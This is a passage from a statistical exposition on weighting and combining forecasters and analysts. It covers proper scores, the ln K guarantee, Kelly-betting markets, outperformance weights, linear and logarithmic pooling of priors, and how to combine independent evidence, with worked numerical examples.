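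The squared-error score penalizes misses less severely than the log score. A forecaster who gives what happened a probability p loses (1 − p)², so the largest possible loss is 1. Like the log score, it is proper, meaning that forecasters expect to do best by announcing what they believe. Dawid and Musio show that adding up any proper score question by question will, under fairly mild conditions, eventually identify the true forecaster if there is one. They are mainly interested in a score for densities that does not change when the density is multiplied by a constant, which removes the arbitrary constant that improper priors introduce. The difference between two such scores is no longer a log Bayes factor, so the connection with posterior weights is lost. The total can also depend on whether the analyst scores the data all at once or one item at a time, which never happens with the log score.

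### A guarantee that needs no true forecaster

Posterior weights are probabilities of being true, and it is hard to say what it would mean for Dora to be true, since her five numbers were guesses about five different things. But the weights also have a second justification, which assumes nothing about how the outcomes came about.

A forecaster's total log loss is the total log score with its sign changed, so lower is better. If K forecasters have equal starting weights and the combined forecast is the weighted average of their forecasts at each question, then the combined forecast's total log loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln K, whatever happens.

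The proof takes a few lines. Before question t, each forecaster's weight is their product so far divided by the sum of everyone's products so far. The combined probability for what happens on question t is therefore

$$\frac{\sum_i P_i(t)}{\sum_i P_i(t-1)} ,$$

where $P_i(t)$ is forecaster i's product after t questions, and $P_i(0) = 1$. Multiply these fractions over all T questions. Each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

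$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_i P_i(T) .$$

So the combined forecast's product is the plain average of the forecasters' products. (In the example, a third of 0.360 is 0.120.) The sum is at least as large as its largest term, so the combined product is at least $P_{\text{best}}/K$. Taking logarithms and changing the signs gives

$$\text{loss of the combined forecast} \le \text{loss of the best forecaster} + \ln K .$$

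Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove the version for unequal starting weights, in which ln K becomes $\ln(1/w_i)$ for a forecaster with starting weight $w_i$. They call this result well known in learning theory and note that it holds even when an adversary chooses the outcomes and the forecasts.

The combined forecast's total loss exceeds the best forecaster's by at most ln K, which is 1.10 for three forecasters, 4.6 for a hundred, and 6.9 for a thousand. This limit doesn't grow with the number of questions. With a hundred forecasters and a thousand questions, the average loss per question is at most 0.0046 worse than the best forecaster's, about the difference between giving 0.700 and giving 0.697 to what happened. The exact shortfall in total loss is $\ln(K w_{\text{best}})$, where $w_{\text{best}}$ is the best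 forecaster's final weight. For Dora that is ln(3 × 0.42), or 0.23.

By the same algebra, the probability that the combined forecast gives to the whole run of outcomes is an average of the forecasters' own probabilities for it, so its total log score can match the best forecaster's but not beat it. Suppose one person gives 0.9 and then 0.1 to what happens on two questions, and another gives 0.1 and then 0.9. After the first question, Bayes weights shift towards the first person, who then does badly on the second. The combined product is 0.09, the same as either person's. Fixed weights of one half would have given 0.5 both times, for a product of 0.25. Fixed equal weights also do better for Dora, Eric and Fay, with a product of 0.140 against 0.120 for the updated weights. Such gains occur when each forecaster knows part of the truth, and Bayes weights are not designed to capture them.

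Over a long run, Bayes factor weights single out one forecaster, as they are designed to. If one person's log score is better than another's by a barely noticeable average of 0.02 per question, then after 500 questions the difference is 10 and the odds are 22,000 to one in that person's favour. Dawid and Musio show that when neither of two models is true, the log Bayes factor still grows in proportion to the amount of data, in favour of the model closer to the true process. A forecaster who was best for years but has since become less accurate keeps a high weight for a long time, because the weight is a product over all past questions, including the early successes.

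The guarantee also depends on updating the weights between questions. If all the questions are open at once, the weights can't change, and the shortfall can grow with every question. If one of two forecasters always gives 0.9 to what happens and the other always gives 0.1, their equal-weight average gives 0.5 each time. After ten questions, the average's total log loss is 5.9 higher than the better forecaster's, while the guaranteed limit is ln 2, or about 0.69.

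### Bettors whose money behaves like posterior weight

Beygelzimer and colleagues were studying prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay a dollar if some event happens. The price, between 0 and 1, works as the market's probability. They asked what happens if everybody bets by the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing the size of a stake so that wealth grows as fast as possible over a long series of bets. Betting everything on each favourable gamble gives the highest expected winnings, and sooner or later it ruins the bettor. The Kelly bettor maximizes the expected logarithm of wealth instead. If the price is c and the bettor believes the probability is p, with p above c, the rule is to stake the fraction

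$$f = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

of their wealth on the event. If p is below c, they stake (c − p)/c on the opposite side.

When the event happens, a bettor who staked the fraction f at price c has the unstaked part, 1 − f, and receives f/c from the contracts. Their wealth is multiplied by

$$1 - f + \frac{f}{c} = 1 + f \times \frac{1-c}{c} = 1 + \frac{p-c}{c} = \frac{p}{c} .$$

If the event happens, a bettor on the other side loses the fraction (c − p)/c of their wealth, which also leaves p/c of it. If the event doesn't happen, each bettor's wealth is multiplied by (1 − p)/(1 − c). This is the updating rule for the weights, with the price in place of the combined forecast. The stakes on the two sides balance only when the price is the wealth-weighted average of the bettors' beliefs, so the price is the combined forecast.

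Dora, Eric and Fay start with 100 dollars each and bet on question 1, where the price settles at 0.767. Dora stakes 14.29 dollars on the event, Fay stakes 57.14 on it, and Eric, who thinks 0.6 is the right price, stakes 21.74 against it. If the event happens, Dora ends with 104.35 dollars, Fay with 117.39 and Eric with 78.26. Their shares of the 300 dollars are 0.348, 0.391 and 0.261, exactly their weights after question 1. If they keep betting this way, they finish the five questions with about 126, 109 and 65 dollars.

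In this version, the ln K guarantee holds because no bettor can own more than all the money. A bettor who starts with a 1/K share and does much better than the market gains a larger share, and with it more influence on the price, so the market can't fall behind for long.

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated a market of 100 Kelly bettors, each with a fixed belief about the probability of a repeated event, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In one run, after the event had happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds, the distribution of wealth across beliefs matched the posterior distribution from a uniform prior. The market as a whole therefore behaved like coin model C, learning as money moved from one bettor to another.

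The result may not hold in a real market, because it assumes that traders take the price as given and that the market charges no fees. It also treats starting wealth as a prior, so a rich newcomer gets the same weight as a trader who became equally rich by forecasting well. A fully rational trader might not bet at all, since the price may already reflect more information than they have.

Many bettors who use the Kelly rule stake only part of what it recommends, say a fifth. Staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is equivalent to full Kelly betting with the belief λp + (1 − λ)c, a weighted average of the bettor's own probability p and the market price c. In a simulation with λ at 0.2, money moved more slowly than posterior weights would, and the price followed recent results most closely. The price was close to a running frequency in which a result counted half as much after about 17 further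 rounds. This may be an improvement when forecasters become less accurate over time.

### When forecasters skip questions

Groups of real people rarely all answer everything, and the weights need everyone's probability for the same data. Suppose the three forecasters start afresh with these answers, again showing the probability given to what happened:

| Question | Dora | Eric | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|
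| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | skipped |
| 2 | skipped | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.4 | skipped | 0.8 |

Dora beats Eric by 2 to 1 on the one question they share. Eric beats Fay by 2 to 1, and Fay beats Dora by 2 to 1. No set of weights can match all three ratios, because Dora's weight would have to be twice Eric's, four times Fay's, and so eight times her own.

Some obvious fixes for missing forecasts are worse than the problem. Using only the questions that everyone answered is sound, but here there are none. Multiplying whatever probabilities each person did give always produces weights, but it rewards people for skipping questions, because every probability below 1 shrinks the product. In the five-question example, Dora would have doubled her product by leaving out question 5. Averaging the log score over the questions each person answered removes that incentive but rewards people for answering only easy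 questions. Somebody whose only forecast was 0.95 on a near-certainty gets a better average (−0.05) than Dora, who answered five uncertain questions (−0.38).

It is better to fill the gap with a forecast that leaves the forecaster's weight unchanged. In the betting version, a bettor who stakes nothing keeps the same wealth, as does one who believes the market price. So when Fay skips a question, the organizer computes the combined forecast from the people who answered and enters it as hers. Everyone then has a probability for every question, and the ln K guarantee applies to the completed records.

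This does not encourage people to skip hard questions. Fay would have finished with a weight of 0.632 instead of 0.364 if she had skipped question 3 in the original example, but she could know that only afterwards. Beforehand, she thought the group was wrong, and anyone who disagrees with the combined forecast expects, by their own probabilities, to raise the logarithm of their weight by answering. The log score guarantees this for the same reason that it rewards honest forecasts. Someone who agrees with the combined forecast expects no change from answering. Choosing easy questions doesn't help either, because the rest of the group will also have given the outcome a high probability.

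Filling gaps this way makes the final weights depend on the order of the questions, which doesn't happen with complete records. In the table above, every forecaster has given 0.8 once and 0.4 once. Filling the gaps in the order shown gives Dora 0.330, Eric 0.317 and Fay 0.353, and a different order could put someone else first. The differences are small, but an organizer who wants to avoid them can fill each gap with the simple average of the answers to that question, which doesn't depend on the weights. That average is 0.6 in all three cases, so everyone ends with one third, as they should. The drawback is that a person's weight then changes slightly on questions they never answered.

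### Counting wins

A rival tradition ignores the size of a win and counts how often each forecaster comes out ahead. Derek Bunn proposed it in 1975 as the outperformance method. With two forecasters, the weight on the first is the estimated chance that the first will do better next time. The user starts with a beta distribution, a standard prior for an unknown chance, whose two parameters $a_1$ and $a_2$ act like imaginary earlier wins for each side. After s real wins for the first forecaster in j contests, the weight is

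$$\frac{a_1 + s}{a_1 + a_2 + j} .$$

With more than two forecasters, the Dirichlet distribution serves the same purpose, and each forecaster's weight is the probability that they are the best of the group.

If each forecaster starts with one imaginary win and ties are split, this method gives Fay a weight of 0.563, Dora 0.250 and Eric 0.188 on the first five questions. Their Bayes weights are 0.364, 0.420 and 0.216. Fay won questions 1, 2 and 5 and shared question 4, and her bad miss on question 3 counts as one loss. It would still count as one loss if she had said 0.01, but her Bayes weight would fall to 0.028.

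Bessler and Chamberlain (1986), in *On Bayesian Composite Forecasting*, applied the method to quarterly forecasts of US hog prices by agricultural economists at the University of Missouri and Purdue University. From 1976 to 1984, Missouri's forecast was closer to the actual price 19 times and Purdue's 16 times, with one tie. If each starts with one imaginary win and we leave out the tie, Missouri's weight is 20/37, or 0.54. If each starts with 200, it is 0.503.

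Missouri's squared errors were also smaller, averaging 14.20 against 19.14. Bayes weights require a probability distribution for each price forecast. If each forecast stands for a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four dollars, about the size of the typical error, the Bayes factor in favour of Missouri is a few hundred to one, and Missouri's weight is above 99 per cent. With a standard deviation of six dollars, the Bayes factor drops to a little more than ten to one. The Bayes weight uses the sizes of the errors, but it depends heavily on a spread that neither university stated. Counting wins requires no such assumption. In Bessler and Chamberlain's data, holding the weights on the two universities near one half did slightly better than letting them move with the wins.

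Bunn's case for his method was partly philosophical. According to Bessler and Chamberlain, he advised against reading a weight as the probability that a model is true, because nobody can ever confirm that. They add that someone might expect a simple extrapolation of past prices to forecast better than an economic model, yet still think the economic model better explains how prices arise. Bunn and Simon French debated the question in the early 1980s. In *Combining forecasts*, a review of the field, Clemen (1989) calls Bunn's approach practical, if not theoretically rigorous.

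Outperformance weights have a theoretical gap in the averaging step. The law of total probability uses the probability of rain given each case. If the case is "Dora's model is true", that probability is Dora's forecast. If the case is only "Dora will turn out closest", it could be almost anything, so Bayes' theorem gives no reason to average the forecasts with these weights. When no forecaster is true, the ln K guarantee still holds for Bayes weights but not for outperformance weights, because a forecaster can win most of the contests narrowly and lose the rest by a wide margin.

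Pairwise win counts can also be circular, even when every forecaster has answered every question. Suppose the rankings on three questions, from best to worst, are Dora, Eric, Fay; Eric, Fay, Dora; and Fay, Dora, Eric. Then Dora beats Eric, Eric beats Fay, and Fay beats Dora, each on two of the three questions. Bunn's version for larger groups avoids this by counting only who came first, which gives each forecaster a weight of one third. Clemen describes another version, by Gupta and Wilton, that takes the odds of better performance for every pair of forecasters and converts them into weights with the analytic hierarchy process.

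When forecasters state probabilities and have answered the same questions, counting wins discards most of the information they gave. Counting wins makes more sense for point forecasts and short records. *Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) reports that it performs well when there is relatively little past data, because the user's prior opinion then has a large influence on the weights.

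## Weighting analysts who bring different priors and models to the same data

Statisticians who study the same data set usually disagree about what to assume before looking at it. One may doubt that a drug could have a large effect while another thinks it quite possible, or one may allow for extreme measurement errors that another rules out. Each analyst's assumptions give a probability to the data, so Bayes' theorem can weight analysts as it weights models. Evans (2025) works out how in *Combining Statistical Evidence When Evidence Is Measured by Relative Belief*, a revision of Evans and Guo (2022), *Combining Evidence*. He first considers analysts who share a model and differ only in their priors for the quantity of interest, then analysts whose models also differ.

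### One model, several priors

Suppose analyst i has the prior $\pi_i(\theta)$ for an unknown θ, and gives the data the marginal likelihood $m_i$. An organizer gives analyst i the prior weight $a_i$, with the weights summing to one, and averages the priors. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the average by the probability of the data given θ, which is the same function for everybody, and rescales:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta) \sum_i a_i \pi_i(\theta)}{\sum_j a_j m_j} .$$

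For each analyst separately, Bayes' theorem says that $p(D \mid \theta)\, \pi_i(\theta) = m_i\, \pi_i(\theta \mid D)$. Substituting this into the numerator gives

$$\pi(\theta \mid D) = \sum_i \frac{a_i m_i}{\sum_j a_j m_j}\, \pi_i(\theta \mid D) .$$

The combined posterior is an average of the analysts' posteriors, with weights that the data have updated. If the $a_i$ are equal, these are the Bayes factor weights.

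For example, Gina and Hugo both saw the ten tosses with seven heads. Gina's prior for the chance of heads is uniform between 0 and 1, and Hugo's is uniform above one half. Their marginal likelihoods are 0.000758 and 0.001344, so equal prior weights become 0.361 for Gina and 0.639 for Hugo. Gina's probability of heads on the next toss is 0.667 and Hugo's is 0.697, so their weighted average is 0.686.

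In a longer example from Evans, three analysts estimate a quantity whose true value is 10 from measurements with a known standard deviation of 1. Their priors are normal with means 12, 9 and 11 and variances 2, 1 and 4. The last row follows from his formula as the number of measurements grows without limit.

| Measurements | Their average | Prior mean 12, variance 2 | Prior mean 9, variance 1 | Prior mean 11, variance 4 |
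|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10.92 | 0.431 | 0.164 | 0.406 |
| 10 | 9.87 | 0.176 | 0.507 | 0.317 |
| 25 | 9.96 | 0.192 | 0.478 | 0.330 |
| 100 | 10.12 | 0.229 | 0.418 | 0.354 |
| Limit | 10 | 0.199 | 0.464 | 0.337 |

The analysts' weights settle at fixed values, whereas weights on rival models usually end up on a single model. In the limit, each analyst's weight is proportional to $a_i$ times the height of their prior at the true value. The value 10 was equally far out in the second and third analysts' priors, but the second's prior was narrower and therefore higher there. An analyst with a very vague prior loses nearly all their weight, for the same reason that a very wide prior lowers a model's marginal likelihood.

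### Multiplying the priors instead

The organizer has another option. The linear pool averages the analysts' probabilities, and the logarithmic pool averages their logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the priors after raising each to the power of its weight:

$$\pi(\theta) \propto \prod_i \pi_i(\theta)^{a_i} .$$

With this pool the data never change the weights. Since the weights sum to one, the probability of the data can go inside the product:

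$$p(D \mid \theta) \prod_i \pi_i(\theta)^{a_i} = \prod_i \big[ p(D \mid \theta)\, \pi_i(\theta) \big]^{a_i} = \prod_i m_i^{a_i} \times \prod_i \pi_i(\theta \mid D)^{a_i} .$$

The marginal likelihoods form a constant that cancels in the rescaling, so the organizer gets the same result by pooling the priors and then updating as by letting each analyst update and then pooling the posteriors with the original weights. Statisticians call a rule with this property externally Bayesian. The linear pool has this property only if one analyst has all the weight.

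Evans treats the linear and logarithmic pools as members of one family, the power means, in which the organizer raises each prior to a power t, takes the average with weights $a_i$, and then takes the t-th root. In the posterior, each weight $a_i$ becomes $a_i m_i^t$, where $m_i$ is the marginal likelihood under analyst i's prior. At t = 1, the linear pool, the ratio of any two analysts' weights is multiplied by the Bayes factor between them. As t shrinks towards 0, the logarithmic pool, the Bayes factors stop affecting the weights.

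Carvalho, Villela and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Inference for the Weights in Logarithmic Pooling*, put a prior on the weights of a logarithmic pool so that the data can influence the pool. Each possible set of weights then gains or loses probability according to how well the resulting pooled prior predicted the data. They find that this works, although for some priors and data sets the data can't determine the weights. They see it as a weakness of the pool that if any analyst with a nonzero weight considers a value impossible, the pool gives that value zero probability.

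### Preserving a consensus about the evidence

Evans prefers the linear pool because of how he measures evidence. His measure is the relative belief ratio, the posterior probability of a value divided by its prior probability. A ratio above 1 is evidence for the value, and a ratio below 1 is evidence against it. By Bayes' theorem, analyst i's ratio for θ is

$$\frac{\pi_i(\theta \mid D)}{\pi_i(\theta)} = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)}{m_i} .$$

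The numerator is the same for all the analysts, so they rank the possible values in the same order. They disagree only about the threshold the numerator must exceed to count as evidence for a value, which is $m_i$ for analyst i. The linear pool's threshold is the average of the $m_i$, weighted by the $a_i$. This average lies between the lowest and highest $m_i$, so if every analyst finds evidence for a value, the pool does too. Evans calls this preserving a consensus and considers it a necessary property.

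His example has two statisticians and two possible values, a and b. The observation has probability 1/4 if a is true and 2/3 if b is true. The first statistician is certain of a, the second gives a probability 1/2, and each statistician has a weight of 1/2.

| | Marginal likelihood | Prior for a | Posterior for a | Relative belief ratio for a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statistician | 0.250 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
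| Second statistician | 0.458 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Linear pool | 0.354 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.250 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

(The paper's formula for the linear pool's ratio, 6/(8 − p₁ − p₂), is left over from the 2022 version, which used different numbers, and would give 0.92. The printed 0.71 is correct.)

The first statistician learns nothing, because data can't change a belief held with certainty, and the second finds evidence against a. Evans thinks the group should conclude that there is some evidence against a, which is the result the linear pool gives. The logarithmic pool gives no evidence either way, which he calls illogical.

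The example needs somebody who is absolutely certain. If the first statistician had given a 0.99, the logarithmic pool's ratio would have been 0.87, which is evidence against a, as it should be. In both versions of the paper Evans conjectures that no power mean ever reverses a consensus outright. That is false, as another small example shows. A part came from one of four factories, and a test gives a result whose probability depends on the factory. Two analysts have equal weights:

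| Factory | Probability of the test result | First analyst's prior | Second analyst's prior | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Posterior for all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.625 | 0.889 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.109 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.109 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.156 | 0.111 |

Both analysts find evidence for factory 4, since its probability rises from 0.10 to 0.111. With the logarithmic pool, factory 4's probability falls from 0.156 to 0.111. The analysts disagreed about factories 2 and 3, so multiplying their priors lowered the probability of both and raised that of the other two before the test.

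But the last column is the same for everyone, so the logarithmic pool has the same final value as the analysts and only its starting value is odd. Evans's argument is therefore strong for someone who wants to report what the data have added, but much weaker for someone who only wants a forecast.

The same table shows a more general defect of the logarithmic pool. Both analysts give "factory 2 or 3" a probability of 0.50. Pooling their answers to that single question gives 0.50, but pooling all four factories and adding the two entries gives 0.22. The linear pool gives 0.50 either way. According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022), no formula can always give the same answer both ways and also be externally Bayesian, except the trivial one that adopts a single analyst's opinion. The paper adds that Dennis Lindley, as well as Genest and Zidek, objected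 to judging pools this way. A pooled distribution doesn't represent any person's belief, so it need not behave like one.

The linear pool has its own defect, because it can make events dependent when every analyst considers them independent. Suppose one analyst gives each of two independent events a probability of 0.9, and another gives each of them 0.1. With equal weights, the pool gives each event 0.5 but gives both together 0.41 instead of 0.25. Evans answers that the pool keeps the events independent if the analysts agree on the probability of at least one of them. He also shows that if every analyst finds the data irrelevant to a value, the data are irrelevant to it under the pool too. That result protects the interpretation of the evidence, but it doesn't correct the joint probability of 0.41.

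### When the models differ too

In the first case the derivation worked because $p(D \mid \theta)$ was a common factor. Now suppose that the analysts want to estimate the same quantity, ψ, but make different assumptions about the data. For example, one assumes normal errors and another assumes errors with heavier tails. Each analyst averages over their other unknowns and gets their own probability of the data for each value of ψ, $m_i(D \mid \psi)$. The organizer can still average the priors for ψ, but there is no longer a single likelihood to multiply that average by.

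Evans fills the gap with Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. Diaconis and Zabell (1982), in *Updating Subjective Probability*, describe it for a set of cases $E_i$, exactly one of which holds. If a person's probabilities for the cases change but the probabilities within each case do not, the new probability of any event A is

$$P^*(A) = \sum_i P(A \mid E_i)\, P^*(E_i) .$$

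They illustrate it with three trials, each giving a one or a zero, where the order carries no information. Someone who changes their mind about how many ones there will be needs only four new probabilities, for zero, one, two and three ones. If these are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the probability that the first trial gives a one is 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 + 0.4, or about 0.67.

In Evans's version, each analyst is a case. The organizer updates the weight on each analyst from $a_i$ to $a_i m_i / \sum_j a_j m_j$, each analyst updates their own beliefs about ψ, and the organizer then averages the analysts' posteriors using the new weights. Evans presents this as a generalization of the original rule, which leaves beliefs within each case unchanged. He notes that the result is the same as Bayesian model averaging. An organizer who treats the choice of analyst as another unknown with prior $a_i$ can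 get the same result from Bayes' theorem alone.

Evans's new idea is to average the analysts' relative belief ratios with the updated weights, so that if every analyst finds evidence in favour of a hypothesis, the average does too. But this average is no longer the ratio of the combined posterior to the combined prior, and the two can point in opposite directions. Suppose that one analyst's probability that a drug works rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and another's rises from 0.10 to 0.20, while the second analyst's model gave the data four times the probability that the first's did. Equal weights become 0.2 and 0.8. Evans's combined ratio is 0.2 × 1.06 + 0.8 × 2 = 1.81, which is evidence that the drug works. But the combined probability that it works falls from 0.50 to 0.35, because the data also shifted weight to the analyst who doubted the drug. Anyone deciding whether to prescribe the drug needs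 that probability. Evans concedes that his ratio is not formally a valid measure of evidence here.

Forecasting belongs to the second case even when the analysts share a model, because the probability of the past data given the next observation depends on each analyst's prior. Evans points out that ordinary conditioning still gives the weighted average of the analysts' predictions, and only his measure of evidence needs the extra argument.

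### Predictions that have nothing to do with the question

A marginal likelihood rewards an analyst for predicting every feature of the data, including features that say nothing about ψ. If each measurement is the true value plus an error, the differences between the measurements and their average depend only on the errors. Statisticians call such a feature ancillary: its distribution doesn't depend on the unknown quantity. Each marginal likelihood splits into two factors,

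$$m_i(D) = p_i(A) \times m_i(D \mid A) ,$$

where A is the ancillary feature. When the analysts share a model, the first factor is the same for all of them and cancels. When their models differ it doesn't, and Evans doubts that the weights are then comparable. He replaces $m_i(D)$ with $m_i(D \mid A)$, so that an analyst gains weight only for predicting the rest of the data.

Evans's weights can differ greatly from those given by the ordinary Bayes factor. Suppose two analysts have the same normal prior for the true value, with mean 10 and variance 1, but one assumes that the errors have a standard deviation of 1 and the other assumes 3. A hundred measurements average 10.12 and have a standard deviation of 1. The ordinary Bayes factor favours the first analyst by about 10²⁸ to one. Evans's weights are 0.51 and 0.49, because both analysts predicted the average about equally well. Evans says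 of a similar example that the analyst with the correct variance will dominate as the data accumulate, but the theorem he cites is about the weights from the ordinary Bayes factor.

In another example, he gives the first of the three analysts above, whose prior mean is 12, a Cauchy model for the errors. The Cauchy distribution has such heavy tails that it has no mean. The data came from a normal distribution. After a hundred measurements, the analyst's weight is 0.224, compared with 0.229 with the correct error model. An ordinary Bayes factor would typically favour normal errors by around a hundred million to one.

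The spread of the measurements seems relevant because it shows which analyst has the right margin of error, even though it gives no information about the true value within either model. The analyst who assumed 3 will report an interval nearly three times too wide. Evans's weights suit an organizer who wants to know whose prior opinion of ψ was closest. The ordinary weights are better for predicting the next measurement.

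His example with real data is a regression of American income per head on investment per head from 1922 to 1941. One analyst assumes normal errors, and the other assumes errors from a t distribution. The t distribution is almost normal at 100 degrees of freedom and has heavier tails at lower values. The analysts share a prior and start with equal weights.

| Degrees of freedom of the rival | 100 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
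|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on normal errors | 0.556 | 0.612 | 0.766 | 0.928 | 0.998 | 1.000 |

The published version and the 2022 version print the same weights. Two nearly identical models get nearly equal weights, as they should, but the rest of the table is harder to trust. Evans explains the preference for normal errors by residual plots that show no problem with normality, yet his method conditions out the pattern of the residuals, which is ancillary. The prior also gives 99 per cent probability to an error standard deviation between about 4 and 16 dollars, while the residuals from the fitted line have a standard deviation of about 26 dollars. Evans tells analysts to revise a prior that conflicts with the data to this extent, though he did find that small changes to the prior made little difference. A journal referee asked him for more simulations of the second case, but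 the published paper has the same examples of it as the 2022 version.

### What an analyst's weight means

If the analysts have rival models, each analyst's weight can be the probability that their model is true. Evans attributes this interpretation to Bunn's *Two Methodologies for the Linear Combination of Forecasts* (1981), which compares weights taken from posterior probabilities with weights that minimize the variance of the forecast error. Bunn meant the outperformance method, however, to avoid talk of true models. The interpretation makes little sense when the analysts differ only in their priors. Gina and Hugo agree about how coins behave, and their priors are opinions, which can be more or less apt but not true.

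Evans takes the prior weight $a_i$ as the organizer's judgement of how well analyst i's prior represents appropriate beliefs about the truth, relative to the other priors. The posterior weight is that judgement revised by how well the analyst predicted the data. Evans and Guo suggest giving more weight to a team with more relevant experience. When nothing like this is known about the analysts, Evans recommends equal weights. He also suggests drawing many random sets of weights near the chosen ones and checking how often the conclusion changes.

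The arithmetic is the same on either reading, but the choice of reading affects which data should count. There is reason to discard the spread of the measurements when judging only the priors, but not when seeking the probability that a model is true. Conditioning on ancillary features therefore fits Evans's reading better than the one he attributes to Bunn. Neither reading settles how to treat analysts who think alike. In Evans's formulas, three colleagues with the same prior count as one analyst with three shares of the weight, so the organizer again has to decide whether to count them as three opinions or one.

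### Analysts with different data

As with models, no Bayes factor exists between analysts who saw different data. Evans's rule is to merge the data first whenever the analysts agree on the model and on the priors for everything except ψ. This puts them back in the first case.

For analysts whose models also differ, he tentatively suggests a formula that uses each analyst's marginal likelihood for their own data, but warns that the weights may not be comparable. They aren't comparable if the amounts of data differ. Suppose Gina tossed the coin ten times and got seven heads, and Ivan, who has the same uniform prior, tossed it twice and got a head and a tail. Their marginal likelihoods are 1/1320 and 1/6, so Ivan gets a weight of 0.995 because he tossed the coin fewer times. If they pool their tosses, both have eight heads in twelve and get equal weights.

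The logarithmic pool doesn't avoid the problem, because pooling before or after the update gives the same answer only if everyone updates on the same data. Suppose Gina and Ivan had each tossed the coin ten times and got seven heads. An equal-weight logarithmic pool of their posteriors would raise each analyst's likelihood to the power of one half, so the result would be the posterior from ten tosses. The group would be no surer after twenty tosses than either analyst was after ten.

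Goudie, Presanis and colleagues (2016), in *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding*, have a better method for data sets that cannot be merged. One of their examples comes from the A/H1N1 influenza pandemic. One model used weekly counts of suspected cases in intensive care, and another used indirect evidence about how severe the infection was. Both had something to say about the total number of intensive care admissions, but their priors for the quantity that linked them, φ, differed. Markov melding replaces those priors with a single pooled prior, linear or logarithmic, and leaves the rest of each model alone. Write $q(\phi)$ for the pooled prior and $L_m(\phi)$ for the probability that model m gives to its own data at each value of φ, averaged over its other unknowns. The combined posterior for φ is then proportional to

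$$q(\phi) \prod_m L_m(\phi) .$$

The organizer pools only the priors, using weights chosen by judgement, and multiplies the evidence from the separate data sets. This assumes that the data sets are independent given φ. Goudie and colleagues warn that the result can mislead if the priors, models and data strongly conflict, and advise investigating any such conflict before combining them.

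## When forecasters hold different information

Markov melding can multiply the evidence from separate data sets because the organizer knows how probable each data set was at every value of the unknown. Usually, though, an organizer has only the probabilities that people announce. Suppose a company asks two advisers whether a merger will go through. Both initially gave it a 50 per cent chance. Each has since talked to a different insider and now says 80 per cent. Assume their evidence is independent: once we know whether the merger went through, knowing what one adviser heard would not help us guess what the other heard.

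Each adviser moved from odds of 1 to odds of 4, so each conversation had a Bayes factor of 4. Together the two conversations multiply the odds by 16, which makes the merger 94 per cent likely. Any weighted average of the advisers' forecasts would still be 80 per cent, because both forecasts are 80 per cent.

This is the main theoretical objection to weighting forecasters as if they were rival models. Model averaging assumes that only one candidate is true, but both advisers are right given what they know, and neither forecast includes what the other adviser learned.

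For any shared starting odds $o_0$ and stated odds $o_1$ and $o_2$, the same reasoning gives

$$o = o_0 \times \frac{o_1}{o_0} \times \frac{o_2}{o_0} = \frac{o_1 o_2}{o_0} .$$

Each additional forecaster contributes another factor $o_i / o_0$. The combined probability depends heavily on the starting probability. If both advisers had started at 90 per cent and come down to 80, each would have received evidence against the event, and the combined probability would be 64 per cent.

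To calculate how much the wrong rule worsens forecasts over many mergers, suppose that half of them go through and that each adviser always gives a calibrated probability of either 80 or 20 per cent. The table gives the average log loss per merger (lower is better) when the advisers have independent evidence and when they have talked to the same insider.

| Rule | Independent evidence | Same evidence |
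|---|---|---|
| One adviser alone | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Bayes weights, in the long run | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Fixed equal average | 0.429 | 0.500 |
| Product rule | 0.374 | 0.615 |

Combining the advisers with Bayes weights does no better than using one adviser, because the combination's total log score can never beat the best adviser's. The fixed average does somewhat better when the advisers disagree, because it then gives the correct probability, 50 per cent. The product rule does best if the advisers' evidence is independent and worst if it isn't.

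### Treating opinions as data

The general solution is to treat a stated probability like any other observation. The decision maker asks how likely these particular statements would be if the event were going to happen, and how likely if it were not:

$$\frac{P(A \mid q_1, q_2)}{P(\text{not } A \mid q_1, q_2)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(\text{not } A)} \times \frac{p(q_1, q_2 \mid A)}{p(q_1, q_2 \mid \text{not } A)} .$$

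Here $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the stated probabilities, and the last factor is a Bayes factor. A forecast of 80 per cent need not justify a probability of 80 per cent. If a forecaster says "80 per cent" three times as often before events that happen as before events that don't, that forecast has a Bayes factor of 3 and moves a decision maker from 50 per cent to 75 per cent.

P. A. Morris set out this framework in 1974 and extended it in 1977 in *Combining Expert Judgments*. He showed that a decision maker should multiply a calibrated expert's probabilities by their own prior and rescale, and he derived a simple multiplicative rule for several experts. Genest and Schervish (1985), in *Modeling Expert Judgments for Bayesian Updating*, derived a similar product formula for experts whose opinions are independent given the outcome. They also found a case that leads to an average. If the decision maker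 has specified only the opinion $\mu_i$ they expect from each expert, and wants one formula that works however the opinions are distributed, it must be

$$P(A) + \sum_i \lambda_i (q_i - \mu_i) .$$

The decision maker chooses the constants $\lambda_i$, within limits that keep the result between 0 and 1. Each announced opinion then affects the result only to the extent that it differs from what the decision maker expected.

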